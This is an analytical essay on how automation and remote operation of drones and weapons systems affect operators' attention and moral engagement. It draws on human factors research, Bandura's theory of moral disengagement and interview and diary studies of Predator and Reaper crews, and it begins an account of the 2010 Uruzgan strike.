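# From controlling to monitoring: attention and moral engagement in remote and automated warfare

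## From operating a machine to supervising it

Remote and automated warfare uses weapons whose operators stay away from the fighting and work through a screen, a data link and a growing amount of software. Its best-known machine is the remotely piloted aircraft, a drone whose crew sits on the ground. Armed forces adopted these aircraft quickly. According to *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems* (Sibley, Coyne and Morrison, 2014), the US Department of Defense's stock of unmanned systems grew more than fortyfold between 2002 and 2010, when they made up 41 per cent of all its aircraft. Britain's Royal Air Force introduced the Reaper, an American drone that carries cameras and missiles, in Afghanistan in 2007.

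Software has taken over more of the work in remote warfare. Remote operators, who direct weapons or vehicles from a distance, used to steer by hand. Many now plot a route and watch the aircraft follow it, and in some headquarters an officer's part in a strike is to approve a target that a program has selected. Two fields are relevant to how this affects the people involved. Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, deals mostly with attention and skill. Moral psychology deals with how people come to do harm and how they feel about it afterwards. Researchers in the two fields seldom cite each other, although a strike by remote control raises the problems of both.

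### One strike, arranged three ways

In July 2016 Peter Lee, who researches the ethics of war at the University of Portsmouth, sat behind a British sensor operator who was guiding a missile onto a man on a motorbike, whom a commander had identified as an enemy fighter. A Reaper crew has three members: a pilot, a sensor operator who runs the camera and guides the weapon, and a mission intelligence coordinator. They see the target on live video and may have watched him for weeks. Once the operational and legal authorisations are in, the pilot makes the final decision to fire. Drawing on 90 interviews with Reaper personnel and people close to them, Lee reports in *The Distance Paradox* that a crew may fire only once for every five or six times it starts this process. After launch, the sensor operator keeps the missile on the target for a flight of about half a minute, and can in principle still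 steer it away.

When aircraft fly themselves, one person can supervise several. Sibley and colleagues, who worked on this arrangement for the US Navy, described a shift from stick-and-rudder flying to maps and waypoints. Most operations at the time still needed three people for each aircraft, and the Department of Defense wanted to reverse that ratio. The supervisor looks at a map, status panels and a message window, sets destinations and ranks targets. They can redirect an aircraft at any moment, but only if something prompts them to. For long stretches, while an aircraft is in transit or circling, they have nothing to do except monitor. Sibley and colleagues give the example of a tired operator who has not scanned the panels for nine minutes while a chat message about an important target nearby sits unread. A message that a child had climbed on behind the motorcyclist could go unread in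 the same way.

In the last arrangement, the officer may never see the road. The officer uses a decision support system, which is software that sorts information and recommends targets or actions while a person formally decides. The system has already searched the sensor data or phone records and produced an entry with an identity, a place and perhaps a score. The officer reads the entry and can approve it, reject it, delay the decision or ask for more evidence. But the officer cannot see which people the software did not select or, at least in the time available, change how it searched.

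Designers face a hard choice about how much such a screen should show. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe two versions of a tool for matching missiles to missions. One listed the missiles' capabilities and the missions' constraints in detail. The other used a search algorithm to narrow the options, then summarised them in a graphic. Military users generally agreed that the detailed version gave them too much work, but felt that the graphic one left out information they needed to understand the problem.

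### Supervisory control, levels of automation and the loop

Engineers call the work in the last two arrangements supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed. Cummings and colleagues stress that the person only intermittently gives the computer commands and gets feedback from it, and the computer runs the vehicle or process in between. The best-known scale for how much the computer does comes from underwater robotics, where divers were reaching the limits of depth and safety. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels of automation. The table paraphrases the shortened version that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, and adds the terms now common in debates about weapons.

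| Level | What the computer does | The person's place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Recommends one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time | On the loop |
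| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Out of the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and itself selects whether to inform the person | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no reference to the person | Out of the loop |

A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop can only watch and veto, and a person out of the loop has no part in the action, though they may learn of it later. These terms match the ten levels only roughly, and some writers would put level 7 on the loop because a supervisor who learns of one action can still prevent the next. The Patriot air-defence missile shows the difference a single level can make. In its semi-automatic mode, which Cummings and colleagues call management by consent, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, or management by exception, the missile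 launches unless the operator rejects the computer's decision within about 15 seconds.

A single scale of automation does not show which parts of a task are automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Software that compiles a target list may do nearly all of the first two stages and most of the selecting, while a person still fires by hand. That person is in the loop by any definition, but most of the judgement that led to the strike took place before they were involved.

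The level of automation also does not show how well a person will perform. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experiment with a dynamic control task, found that people who generated options jointly with the system did worse than either people or the system alone. When the system took over the selecting, operators had less work and understood the situation better, contrary to the simple expectation that automation makes people inattentive, although overall performance improved only slightly. Jamieson and Skraaning go further, reporting that after twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, human factors models had shown little use in predicting how operators would perform. The levels are useful for describing who does what, but researchers have to observe whether a person in a given position pays attention.

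### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic account of why attention suffers is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was written about chemical plants and flight decks. It describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove them by automating everything that can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which form an arbitrary collection, and gets little support in doing them. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

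Operators need skill to take over, and that skill fades without use. Bainbridge notes that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with very few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. An expert who has spent months watching may have become a novice again. They also cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Something unusual has usually gone wrong by the time anyone needs to take over, so the job requires more skill than average from an operator who is out of practice.

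Operators' knowledge of a process also fades when they don't use it. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching does not replace that experience. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manual plants, they would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once after a long spell of passive watching must do so without that understanding. A supervisor of several drones would face the same problem when taking over a camera halfway through a chase, without having seen who got into the car.

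Bainbridge argued that operators cannot solve this problem by watching more carefully, citing vigilance research that Norman Mackworth published in 1950. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Psychologists call the fall in detection over a watch the vigilance decrement. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Keeping a written log does not ensure attention, since people can write numbers down without taking them in. Operators also stop checking a system that has worked acceptably for months, a tendency that later experimenters measured as automation complacency. The automatic controls may also compensate for a developing fault, hiding it until it is beyond control.

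A plant installs a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. Even a fully alert operator could not do this properly. Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task," because the operator cannot follow the rules through in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

This last step applies only partly to weapons, because it assumes that designers can fully specify the decision, as they can for the temperature in a reactor vessel. Whether a man on a motorbike is a fighter is harder to specify, and an officer may have information about the village or the informant that the software lacks. A human check can therefore be meaningful, but only if the officer has time and access to the evidence, and forms a view before seeing the software's answer.

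Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, gives the reason in mathematical form. Let *b* be the chance that a system makes an error on a given case, and *t* the chance that the checker misses such an error. If nothing links the two except the case itself, then

P(error gets through) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

Here E is the average over all cases, and Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two chances rise and fall together. Suppose that software errs on 10 cases in every 100 and that an officer's average chance of missing an error is 20 per cent. If the two chances are unrelated, 2 errors in 100 cases get through. If the officer misses errors in all the cases where the software errs, all 10 get through, although neither average has changed. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's recommendation before forming a view no longer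 judges independently of it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to let a recommendation, or the lack of one, replace their own look at the evidence.

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. She also recommended that automatic systems make their failures obvious. If people must check a computer's decisions, she wrote, the computer should reach them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even where that is technically inferior. These measures cost money or reduce performance, and the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, later included a similar principle in its design standard, that users should have meaningful tasks at every level of automation because nobody can stay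 aware of a system's state passively. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the argument to designers' attitudes. It argues that training, procedures and automation mostly aim to suppress human variability, yet few of them would work if people did not keep adapting to circumstances that the designers had not foreseen.

### Moral disengagement

Bainbridge's operator wants to do the job well and fails because of problems of practice and attention, not conscience. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, asked how people with ordinary moral standards can do serious harm and still think well of themselves. He called the mental processes involved moral disengagement. People usually refrain from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, but that self-censure works only when something activates it. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes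 eight ways people keep it inactive.

Several of these mechanisms change how people see the harmful act. Moral justification presents killing as the defence of one's country or of world peace, which lets armies turn civilians into fighters without changing their personalities. Euphemistic labelling describes a bombing raid as "servicing the target". Advantageous comparison sets the harm beside something worse, as when defenders of the Vietnam War compared its destruction with life under Communism.

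Other mechanisms make a person's own role seem smaller. In displacement of responsibility, people attribute the act to whoever ordered it. The review *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force* gives the example of a soldier who carries out a command and leaves its moral burden with the officer. Diffusion of responsibility divides the act among many people, each with a small task that seems harmless by itself. In *Disengaging morality from robotic war*, Bandura (2017) describes how, in the American drone campaign, lawyers approved strikes, agencies nominated the people to kill, and officials along several chains of command could each regard the decision as somebody else's.

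The remaining mechanisms concern the consequences and the victims. People may disregard or distort the consequences, which is easiest when they cannot see them. Bandura wrote in 1999 of an era of "faceless warfare" in which computers and lasers deliver destruction from far away. Dehumanisation strips the enemy of human qualities, as American troops did when they called the Vietnamese "gooks". Attribution of blame makes the victims responsible for their own deaths. Lee quotes James McCudden, a British fighter pilot of the First World War, who wrote that a German crew he had shot down deserved to die, since they must have been slack and lazy in training.

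Laboratory evidence supports parts of the theory. In 1975 Bandura and two colleagues let volunteers punish other people's mistakes with electric shocks, which nobody actually received. Volunteers chose harsher shocks when a group shared the decision, and harsher still when they had heard the recipients described in dehumanising terms. Bandura also drew on work by Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann to argue that disengagement is easiest for intermediaries in a hierarchy, who neither make the decision nor carry it out. An officer who passes a software recommendation on to a strike cell may be close to that position, except that the decision is formally theirs.

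The theory's fit with drone crews is more doubtful. By 2017 Bandura no longer described the enemy as faceless. He wrote that operators see the carnage in gruesome detail, but still described them as switching their morality off for the shift and on again at home. He conceded that information on the pilots' attitudes and inner life was lacking. Lee (2017) replied in *Drone crews and moral engagement*, drawing on interviews with 72 members of the British Reaper community. The crews had regularly refused shots that might kill civilians, and Lee took the distress some of them felt as a sign of moral engagement. Bandura (2017) answered in *Moral disengagement revisited* that soldiers engage morally with the mission while disengaging from the killing it requires.

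That answer may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because calm and anguish can both be taken as evidence for it. Lee and Bandura also disagreed about a sensor operator's remark that Islamic State was the easiest enemy to fight, given its treatment of gay men and Yazidi women. Lee considered the remark a legitimate moral comparison, while Bandura considered it dehumanisation. The eight mechanisms are most useful as a list of things to look for, but a squadron's use of the word "jackpot" does not establish that anyone there has stopped caring.

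### Three kinds of distance

Much of this argument draws on an older claim by Dave Grossman, a retired US Army officer, that most people intensely resist killing another human being and that this resistance weakens as the target gets farther away. In Grossman's account, bomber crews in the Second World War were "protected by distance" and could deny to themselves that they were trying to kill anyone in particular. Part of the evidence is weak, because Grossman relied on S. L. A. Marshall's figures for how few American infantrymen fired their weapons in that war, and historians have doubted that Marshall ever gathered the data for them. But the idea that killing is easier from far away does not depend on those figures alone, and for a long time the history of air power seemed to support it. Lee traces how the range grew from about 100 yards when McCudden opened fire in January 1918 to 25,000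 feet for the bombers of the next war and more than 500 kilometres for the Storm Shadow cruise missile in 2003.

The Reaper broke the pattern because its crews sit in Nevada or Lincolnshire, thousands of miles from their targets, but at full camera resolution their view is now not much different from McCudden's at 100 yards. Lee cites Blair and House, who also write on remote air operations and proposed that cognitive distance is what counts. This depends on how sharp the picture is and how long the crew has been watching. The word "distance" had been used for more than one thing, and it helps to distinguish three.

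Physical distance is the space between the person and the target, and it helps keep the person safe. Distance through a screen is the loss of what the display leaves out, such as faces, sounds and the street just outside the frame. This loss can be large or small at any range, so physical distance alone does not show that drones breed "cubicle warriors" who kill without feeling. *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* objects to absolute portraits of these crews as either traumatised heroes or "joystick warriors". Distance through delegation is the amount of finding, judging and acting that a machine does between the person's decision and the harm. Mary Cummings has used the term "moral buffer" for an interface or automated aid that makes users feel less responsible. Such a buffer can exist even when the picture is perfect.

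Real cases combine physical distance, what the operator sees and how much the operator controls in different ways. A wartime bombardier flew far above the city and saw no individuals, but released the bombs by hand. A Reaper crew is much farther away, but sees a great deal and still aims its own weapons. The operator of a Patriot battery works near the launcher, within reach of the enemy, but sees only symbols on a radar display, and in automatic mode the computer has already decided whether to fire. The Patriot operator should be the most engaged of the three if physical distance matters most, but the work of Bainbridge and Bandura gives reasons to expect otherwise.

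Any such case therefore raises two questions. One is whether the person paid attention, meaning that they took in the available evidence while something could still change. The other is whether they felt answerable for what happened to the people at the other end. Researchers study attention through missed signals, response times and eye movements, and look for answerability in interviews, refusals to fire and later distress, so a good measure of one may be no guide to the other. A crew can follow a man closely for a week and feel nothing when he dies, and an officer who feels fully responsible for a decision can still approve the wrong name because the screen showed no sign of the mistake. Bandura cites a 1970 experiment by Harvey Tilker in which even a strong sense of personal responsibility did little to restrain people who could not see the harm they were doing.

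## How Predator and Reaper crews respond to killing

Crews of the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, still aim and fire the weapons themselves, usually from a base in the United States, and can see in detail what a missile does. If physical distance and a screen were enough to make people indifferent to killing, these crews should be indifferent. Philosophers argued about this for some years before anyone interviewed a large number of crew members who had killed.

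### The "cubicle warrior"

The fullest argument that remote operators kill with indifference appeared in 2010 and described them as "cubicle warriors". It starts from the common view that people are responsible for a decision only if they made it freely and knew, or should have known, what it involved. Remote operators run no physical risk, and killing takes little effort. Their controls resemble those of the computer games that many recruits grew up with and that armed forces use in training. According to the argument, this conditions operators to see the enemy as less than human and concentrate on hitting the target. Dehumanisation is one of Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement, so the guilt that might have stopped them never arises. Operators who half believe they are playing a game are also not fully aware of what they are doing, so they do not meet the knowledge condition and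 nobody can reasonably hold them responsible for the deaths.

Detachment can also protect civilians, because soldiers who are frightened, angry or grieving are dangerous to them. When the US Army Surgeon General's office surveyed American troops in Iraq in 2006, fewer than half agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent would have treated every civilian as an insurgent. Troops who were anxious or had lost a comrade were more likely to say they had mistreated civilians. Remote operators have fewer of these reasons to harm civilians.

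The rest of the argument is a forecast about the move from controlling a weapon to monitoring one. Psychologists use the term locus of control for how far people believe that outcomes depend on them. People who see little connection between their own behaviour and the result are more likely to go along with harmful decisions, and the argument expects three developments to weaken that connection:

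- Designers may replace live video with abstract images to spare operators stress. In the extreme case, an operator would kill real people while believing that the figures on the screen belonged to a game.
- Engineers may add an "ethical governor", software that checks an attack against the laws of war and advises against it or refuses to carry it out. Operators may then leave the moral judgement to the machine, which would make it a moral buffer in Cummings's sense.
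- Faster systems may merge many sources into one clean picture that the operator must act on at once, without knowing what the software combined or discarded.

The argument had little evidence behind it as a description of crews in 2010. Most of the research it used was about unethical decisions in general or people's support for military attacks. Its only testimony of callousness was two remarks in P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War*. In one, a young drone pilot compared the work to a video game that could get "a little bloodthirsty". The other, that killing people was like squashing an ant, is evidence of callousness at close range rather than through a screen. It came from an American infantryman in Iraq, who told the journalist Andrew Tilghman in 2006 about shooting a man at a checkpoint.

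The argument's step from numbness to ignorance is also too quick. An operator can feel nothing and still know that the figure on the screen is a man who is about to die. Since the condition of knowledge covers what people should know, an operator would have little excuse for forgetting this. The proposal to make the images more abstract also fits badly with the rest of the argument. If the screen had already numbed operators, they would not need protection from the images, and the argument itself includes reports of fatigue and of tension in Predator operators' home lives.

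### Empathy through a camera

Coeckelbergh (2013), in *Drones, information technology, and distance*, starts from a similar worry. A person fighting hand to hand sees the opponent's face and feels the opponent's body, and each new weapon since the thrown stone has taken some of that away. On a screen, the opponent may appear as a target before the pilot has had any chance to see a person. But Coeckelbergh's conclusion changed because drone crews spend most of their time watching. Over days or months, a crew may see a man play with his children and go about his work, and its members start to imagine his life, which Coeckelbergh calls "empathic bridging". The camera restores some of what distance removed, and it keeps running after the strike. A drone operator quoted in the article had watched bodies being carried from a house and women mourning, whereas the crew that bombed Hiroshima saw a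 flash and a cloud.

Coeckelbergh compares bridging to ethical hacking, because a technology meant for finding and killing people gives its users reasons not to kill them. He grants that bridging does not generally prevent crews from killing and that it is weaker than between people who fight at close range. Some of it comes only afterwards, when a pilot at home remembers the target as a father who played with his children. The evidence comes from press interviews, and the officers who talk to reporters may not be typical. Coeckelbergh recognises the reliance on interviews as a limitation.

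If the screen numbs crews, those who have killed should report little feeling about it. If long surveillance creates empathy, they should react more strongly to a killing when they have watched the person for a long time, and perhaps when the picture is sharper.

### Interviews with people who had killed

Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Campo, a US Air Force officer who had flown the F-16, the Predator and the Reaper, tested these expectations in a study completed in 2015. Earlier surveys of drone crews had included many people who had never fired a weapon. Campo interviewed 113 pilots and sensor operators from 13 squadrons, all of whom had fired a weapon or guided one to its target, and excluded two who were sure they had not killed anyone. The remaining 111 made up about 4 per cent of the Air Force's Predator and Reaper crew members. The interviews were private and anonymous and lasted 50 minutes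 on average. Campo took notes by hand because nearly all the squadrons restricted electronic devices.

Campo asked about each person's first kill and sorted the answers by whether the emotions were positive or negative. For negative emotions, Campo also recorded whether they lasted more than 48 hours, whether they disrupted work or home life, and whether the person felt that they had recovered. All but three of the 111 remembered physical signs of nerves before their first shot, such as shaking hands or difficulty speaking. Eighty-two people, or 74 per cent, reported a significant emotional reaction to the first kill. Sixty-three had positive emotions and 36, about a third of the group, had negative ones. Each figure includes the 17 people who had both. These 17 were typically glad that the mission had succeeded or that they had helped troops on the ground, and sorry to have taken a life.

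Most of the negative reactions were short. Ten people had one that lasted longer than 48 hours, and seven said it had disrupted their lives. All seven had started their Air Force careers in the drone force. One was a sensor operator who called their two strikes "standard." The sight of the first dead body stayed with the operator, who could not talk at home that night. Some days later, the operator began to think about a child growing up without a father. After two weeks, the operator broke down and went to a chaplain to ask whether God accepted the work.

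These figures rule out the idea that crews in general feel nothing. Campo also reports that 94 per cent had some psychological response to their first kill, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because it includes "cognitive" responses, such as a sense of accomplishment. Of those who had a cognitive response, 93 per cent reported a positive one. Someone who felt only satisfaction at an accurate shot would count towards the 94 per cent and could still be a "cubicle warrior".

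About 84 per cent of those who answered said they were mentally engaged in combat despite the distance. The other 14 sometimes or often felt disconnected, which implies that about 86 of the 111 answered the question. The question was also ambiguous, because Campo meant a connection to the distant battlefield, but some crew members were apparently thinking of how little contact they had with the ground troops they supported. Thirteen of the 14 who felt disconnected had reacted to their first kill in some way. One crew member's answer closely resembled Bandura's theory: "I want to be disconnected. It helps me prevent the remorse."

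Nobody in the study thought that flying a drone was a video game. Campo invited that answer by asking how crew members knew that the video in their cockpit was not a game, and many had already heard the comparison from friends and family and resented it. Two people did say that the work felt like a game while they were gathering intelligence, but that the feeling vanished once a strike was likely. One of them described an instant mental switch. Campo was less sure that everyone can switch so fast, and suggested that long gaps between kills may make crews complacent, so that a crew moving suddenly from watching to firing may not have time to take in what it is about to do. Bainbridge's plant operators faced the same problem. If this applies to drone crews, they are most likely to lose their sense of reality during the long periods of surveillance that Coeckelbergh hoped would create empathy.

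### Refusals and doubtful strikes

Crews' actions before a strike are better evidence of moral engagement than their feelings after it. Four people in Campo's study, just under 4 per cent, had deliberately opted out of a mission to avoid killing. Two told their superiors, and two quietly adjusted the flying schedule. Four more disliked killing but carried on out of duty or loyalty to their squadron. A psychologist at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada told Campo that at least ten crew members had come off flying duties in four years because of an aversion to killing. These crews were much farther from their targets than what Grossman called maximum range, at which he had found no case of anyone refusing to kill.

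A larger group had held back from a particular strike. Campo asked some of the interviewees whether they had ever come close to firing without finishing the attack, and 22 of them, more than a third of those asked, described similar cases. They had orders to strike, but something about the target or its surroundings felt wrong, so they delayed, tried to work out what was happening, and then recommended or demanded a different course of action. All 22 believed they had prevented unintended deaths.

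These accounts are the study's best evidence that distant operators use their own judgement. Lee heard similar accounts from British crews, who had also refused shots that might have killed civilians. But Campo had no mission records to check whether the people on the screen were civilians. People also remember the strikes they stopped more readily than the doubts they ignored, and nobody counted how often a crew had felt the same unease and fired anyway. The 22 accounts show that crews sometimes intervene, but not how often they catch mistakes.

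### What made reactions stronger

Some people who had felt little after their first kill described strong reactions to later ones, so Campo also compared first strikes with more troubling kinds of missions. The table shows how many people reported an emotional reaction. It combines near misses with actual harm, and its first row excludes first strikes that also belong in another row.

| Event | Any emotional reaction | Negative reaction |
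|---|---|---|
| First strike | 72% | 28% |
| Friendly troops in danger | 89% | 53% |
| Near or actual collateral damage | 78% | 67% |
| Near or actual unintended casualties | 82% | 73% |

Campo describes a negative reaction as 7.2 times more likely after near or actual unintended casualties than after a first strike. But 7.2 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when an outcome is common, and the table shows a rate about 2.6 times as high. The groups are also small. Campo withheld their sizes for security reasons, but the published percentages are consistent with 19 people for missions with troops in danger, nine for collateral damage and 11 for unintended casualties. All three differences in negative reactions reached or came close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. However, the tests assume that the groups contain different people, and here the same person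 could appear in more than one.

Even with these doubts, the pattern helps in judging the dispute between Lee and Bandura. The distress over friendly troops fits Bandura's view that soldiers engage with the mission but not with the killing. One pilot wept in the interview over soldiers who had died two years earlier while the aircraft circled overhead. But the rate of negative reactions was highest after strikes that hurt or nearly hurt people who were not the target, and a crew that cared only about its own side should not be much troubled by those. Fear of an investigation may explain some of these reactions. Other crew members were plainly upset about the dead, including people they had meant to kill, and several said they felt bad for the man's family.

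Reactions also varied with pilots' previous experience and with how squadrons spent time after a strike. Only one of ten former fighter or bomber pilots had a negative emotional reaction to a first drone strike, compared with 12 of 27 who had come from transport or reconnaissance aircraft, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Sensor operators reported more negative reactions than pilots on nearly every measure, even though the pilot has the final say over firing. In squadrons where people commonly spent time together after a strike, 15 per cent reported a negative emotional reaction to their first kill, compared with 36 per cent in other squadrons.

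### Familiarity without attachment

Campo found no evidence that long surveillance changed how crew members reacted to killing. Several people had tracked a target for an extended period before killing him, but none recalled a particular reaction because of it, and all denied forming a personal connection. High-definition video, which the Air Force had recently introduced, had no apparent effect either. Crew members noticed more gore but said it did not bother them.

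This counts against Coeckelbergh's account, at least in the simple form in which more watching produces more empathy. It also casts doubt on the forecast about abstract images, because if sharpening the picture did not increase distress, making it vaguer might not reduce distress much. But the evidence is not strong. Campo could not say how many people had tracked targets for a long time or for how long, and he relied on what they remembered rather than comparing them with a matched group. Air Force pilots may also be reluctant to tell a senior officer that they felt close to an enemy.

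People may be franker in a diary than in an interview. Rauch and Ansari, in *Waging War from Remote Cubicles*, analysed 43 diaries that people in the US drone programme had kept for their own reasons and that the Air Force had neither requested nor seen. The researchers also held 43 interviews and visited a base several times. They found much of the closeness that Campo's interviewees denied, and called it "distanciated intimacy". One diarist had followed a family through a wedding and several burials, some of which resulted from strikes by the diarist's own unit. Another wrote that ordinary people in Afghanistan had much the same problems as Americans. The same diarist described the half minute after impact when smoke fills the monitors and one wonders whether the right person is dead and whether there were children.

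The difference in method probably explains part of the disagreement, but the diarists were also an unusual group, because they wrote down their feelings and the researchers found them through referrals from one participant to the next. The two studies also differed somewhat in subject. Campo asked about attachment to the person killed, while many of the diary entries concern bystanders and daily life in the background.

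Familiarity can also fall well short of empathy. On quiet night shifts, one crew would fly over a rural area to look in on a local woman they had nicknamed after Kim Kardashian and catch up on her love life. They knew her as viewers know a television character. Such affection might make a crew hesitate before firing near her house, but it might equally be a way to pass the time. Coeckelbergh's argument depends on that hesitation, and a crew's knowledge of someone's routine does not establish that they would hesitate.

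The diaries show that closeness can come with serious moral conflict. The diarists were proud of protecting troops and ashamed of fighting with "no skin in the game". Some said they had little information about why a particular person had become their target. Rauch and Ansari found four ways of coping. Some diarists fell back on the values they had held before, while others found new meaning in the work and came to see it positively. A third group avoided thinking about its morality, and a fourth could not reconcile themselves to it and left. Avoidance looks a lot like moral disengagement, but these people had felt the conflict first. Bandura's theory tends to present disengagement as what allows a person to act, but in the diaries it also appears as a response to having acted. An interviewer who met the same person years later could easily mistake that response for never having cared.

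### Killing, shift work and mental health

The US Air Force psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,094 drone crew members for *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder in United States Air Force "Drone" Operators* (2014). About 11 per cent reported high levels of distress, and 1.6 per cent reported high levels of post-traumatic stress symptoms. In another paper the group published that year, 4.3 per cent of 1,084 operators had symptoms that met the diagnostic criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Both papers describe these rates as lower than those usually found among soldiers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan.

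Jean Otto and Bryant Webber used medical records instead, in *Mental health diagnoses and counseling among pilots of remotely piloted aircraft in the United States Air Force* (2013). They compared 709 drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft and, after adjusting for differences such as age and earlier deployments, found no significant difference in mental health problems. The records may miss many problems, because pilots can lose their flying status if they are diagnosed. Still, drone crews seem to have the same kinds of problems as other military pilots, and not to suffer more from them.

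Chappelle's respondents named too few staff, extra administrative duties, rotating shifts and long hours as their main sources of stress. The people in Rauch and Ansari's study worked shifts of at least eight hours for six days in a row, then had three days off, without the clear end that a deployment abroad would have had. One operator described stopping at Walmart for groceries on the way home from a combat mission, and called the change from war to family life the hardest part of the job. Another diarist felt like a factory worker rather than a soldier.

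A survey of a whole workforce will rank common problems above rare ones, however severe the rare ones are. This weakens the conclusion, which some writers draw from this evidence, that drone crews suffer more from bad rosters than from killing. Suppose one crew member in ten has been involved in a strike that killed a bystander, and half of those people, or 5 per cent of the workforce, are badly distressed by it. If night shifts badly distress 10 per cent of everybody, shifts will look like twice as large a problem, even though the strike was five times as likely to harm someone involved in it. Campo made a similar criticism of the earlier surveys, which mixed people who had killed with people who had not, counted both witnessing a killing and the change to civilian life as "combat stress", and recorded how people felt at the time of the survey, which could be years after the event.

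PTSD may also be the wrong thing to look for. Drone crews are not in physical danger, and their distress more often involves guilt or shame. Lasting distress of this kind is usually called moral injury, and it comes from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. The sensor operator who went to the chaplain fits the first part of that definition, and the pilot who wept over the dead soldiers fits the second. The PTSD checklist that Chappelle's group used and counts of diagnoses do not measure moral injury directly, so the low rates in these studies do not show that it is rare. The interviews and diaries show that it occurs, but not how often.

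The effects of poor working conditions and of killing probably make each other worse. The sensor operator delayed seeking help because the squadron was short-staffed and others would have had to cover the missed shifts. Campo attributes the lack of socialising after missions mainly to the same shortage. Everyone who reported a disruptive emotional reaction to a first kill came from a squadron where such socialising was uncommon, apart from one person whom Campo did not ask about it. A strike may therefore cause the distress, and understaffing may prolong it. If so, more staff would help even those whose distress began with a killing.

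### Distress and restraint

Both sides in the argument about drone crews have treated suffering as a sign of conscience. Campo's study probably understates severe distress, because people whom a strike had affected badly enough to end their careers were no longer in the squadrons. Campo was also an officer in the community under study and had an interest in showing that its members were not callous. However, crew members trusted the interviews enough to admit avoiding missions without their commanders' knowledge. Because the study has no comparison group of infantry or bomber crews, Campo accepts that fighting from behind a computer may be less emotionally powerful than fighting on a battlefield, and concludes only that crews' engagement has not fallen to zero.

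Even perfect data on distress would not show whether crews are careful about whom they kill. Distress mostly comes after a strike, too late to protect anyone from it. The four people who disliked killing but carried on still fired when they had to. Concern for friendly troops, one of the strongest sources of emotion in the study, gives a crew a reason to shoot sooner. A person can grieve over a strike that was lawful and carefully planned, as the sensor operator did, or over one they should have questioned but did not.

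Calm is just as hard to interpret. One pilot in Campo's study had killed in three engagements, each in support of ground troops, and remembered no lasting emotional trouble. "I take no pain and no pride in what we do," the pilot said. But this pilot had thought about killing beforehand, regarded the people on the screen as real, and was angry with young intelligence staff who celebrated strikes. Those staff watched the same video on a larger screen but did not have to fire. They seem closer to the "cubicle warrior" than the pilot does, which suggests that responsibility for the shot can matter more than the quality of the picture. Campo also met intelligence staff who were badly affected by the killing, so not being responsible for the shot does not reliably protect people.

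Campo found that groups who felt readier to kill had fewer negative reactions, and recommended more training in the mental side of killing before crews join a squadron. Such training may help people to act responsibly under pressure and recover afterwards. It may also supply the justifications that, in Bandura's theory, allow people to kill without self-reproach. Since either effect could result in a low rate of distress, researchers would need to know what crews noticed, questioned and said before they fired in order to tell the two apart.

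## The Uruzgan strike of February 2010

The public record of one strike shows much of what the drone crew noticed, questioned and said beforehand. On 21 February 2010 a Predator crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada followed three vehicles through the mountains of southern Afghanistan for more than three and a half hours, until two US Army helicopters destroyed them. Everyone inside was a civilian. Most were Hazaras, a minority that the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety. They included students, shopkeepers, men hoping to find work in Iran, and families on their way to see doctors or relatives.

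Major General Timothy McHale led the Army's investigation. The Pentagon released the file, more than 2,000 pages long, in 2011 after a court challenge by the American Civil Liberties Union. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the crew's radio calls and cockpit conversation. The geographer Derek Gregory used the file and the transcripts to write a long reconstruction on the blog Geographical Imaginations. *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) covers the hours up to half past five, and *Under Afghan Skies (3)* continues almost to the strike.

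### Suspicion before the first clear look

A twelve-man US Special Forces team had landed near the village of Khod at about 3 a.m., with some fifty Afghan police and soldiers, to look for a bomb factory. Their orders did not allow them to start searching until 6.15, so they waited in the dark and listened to intercepted radio messages calling Taliban fighters together for an attack. Their air controller, the Air Force sergeant who spoke to the aircraft, was on a last mission before going home and later described being very anxious.

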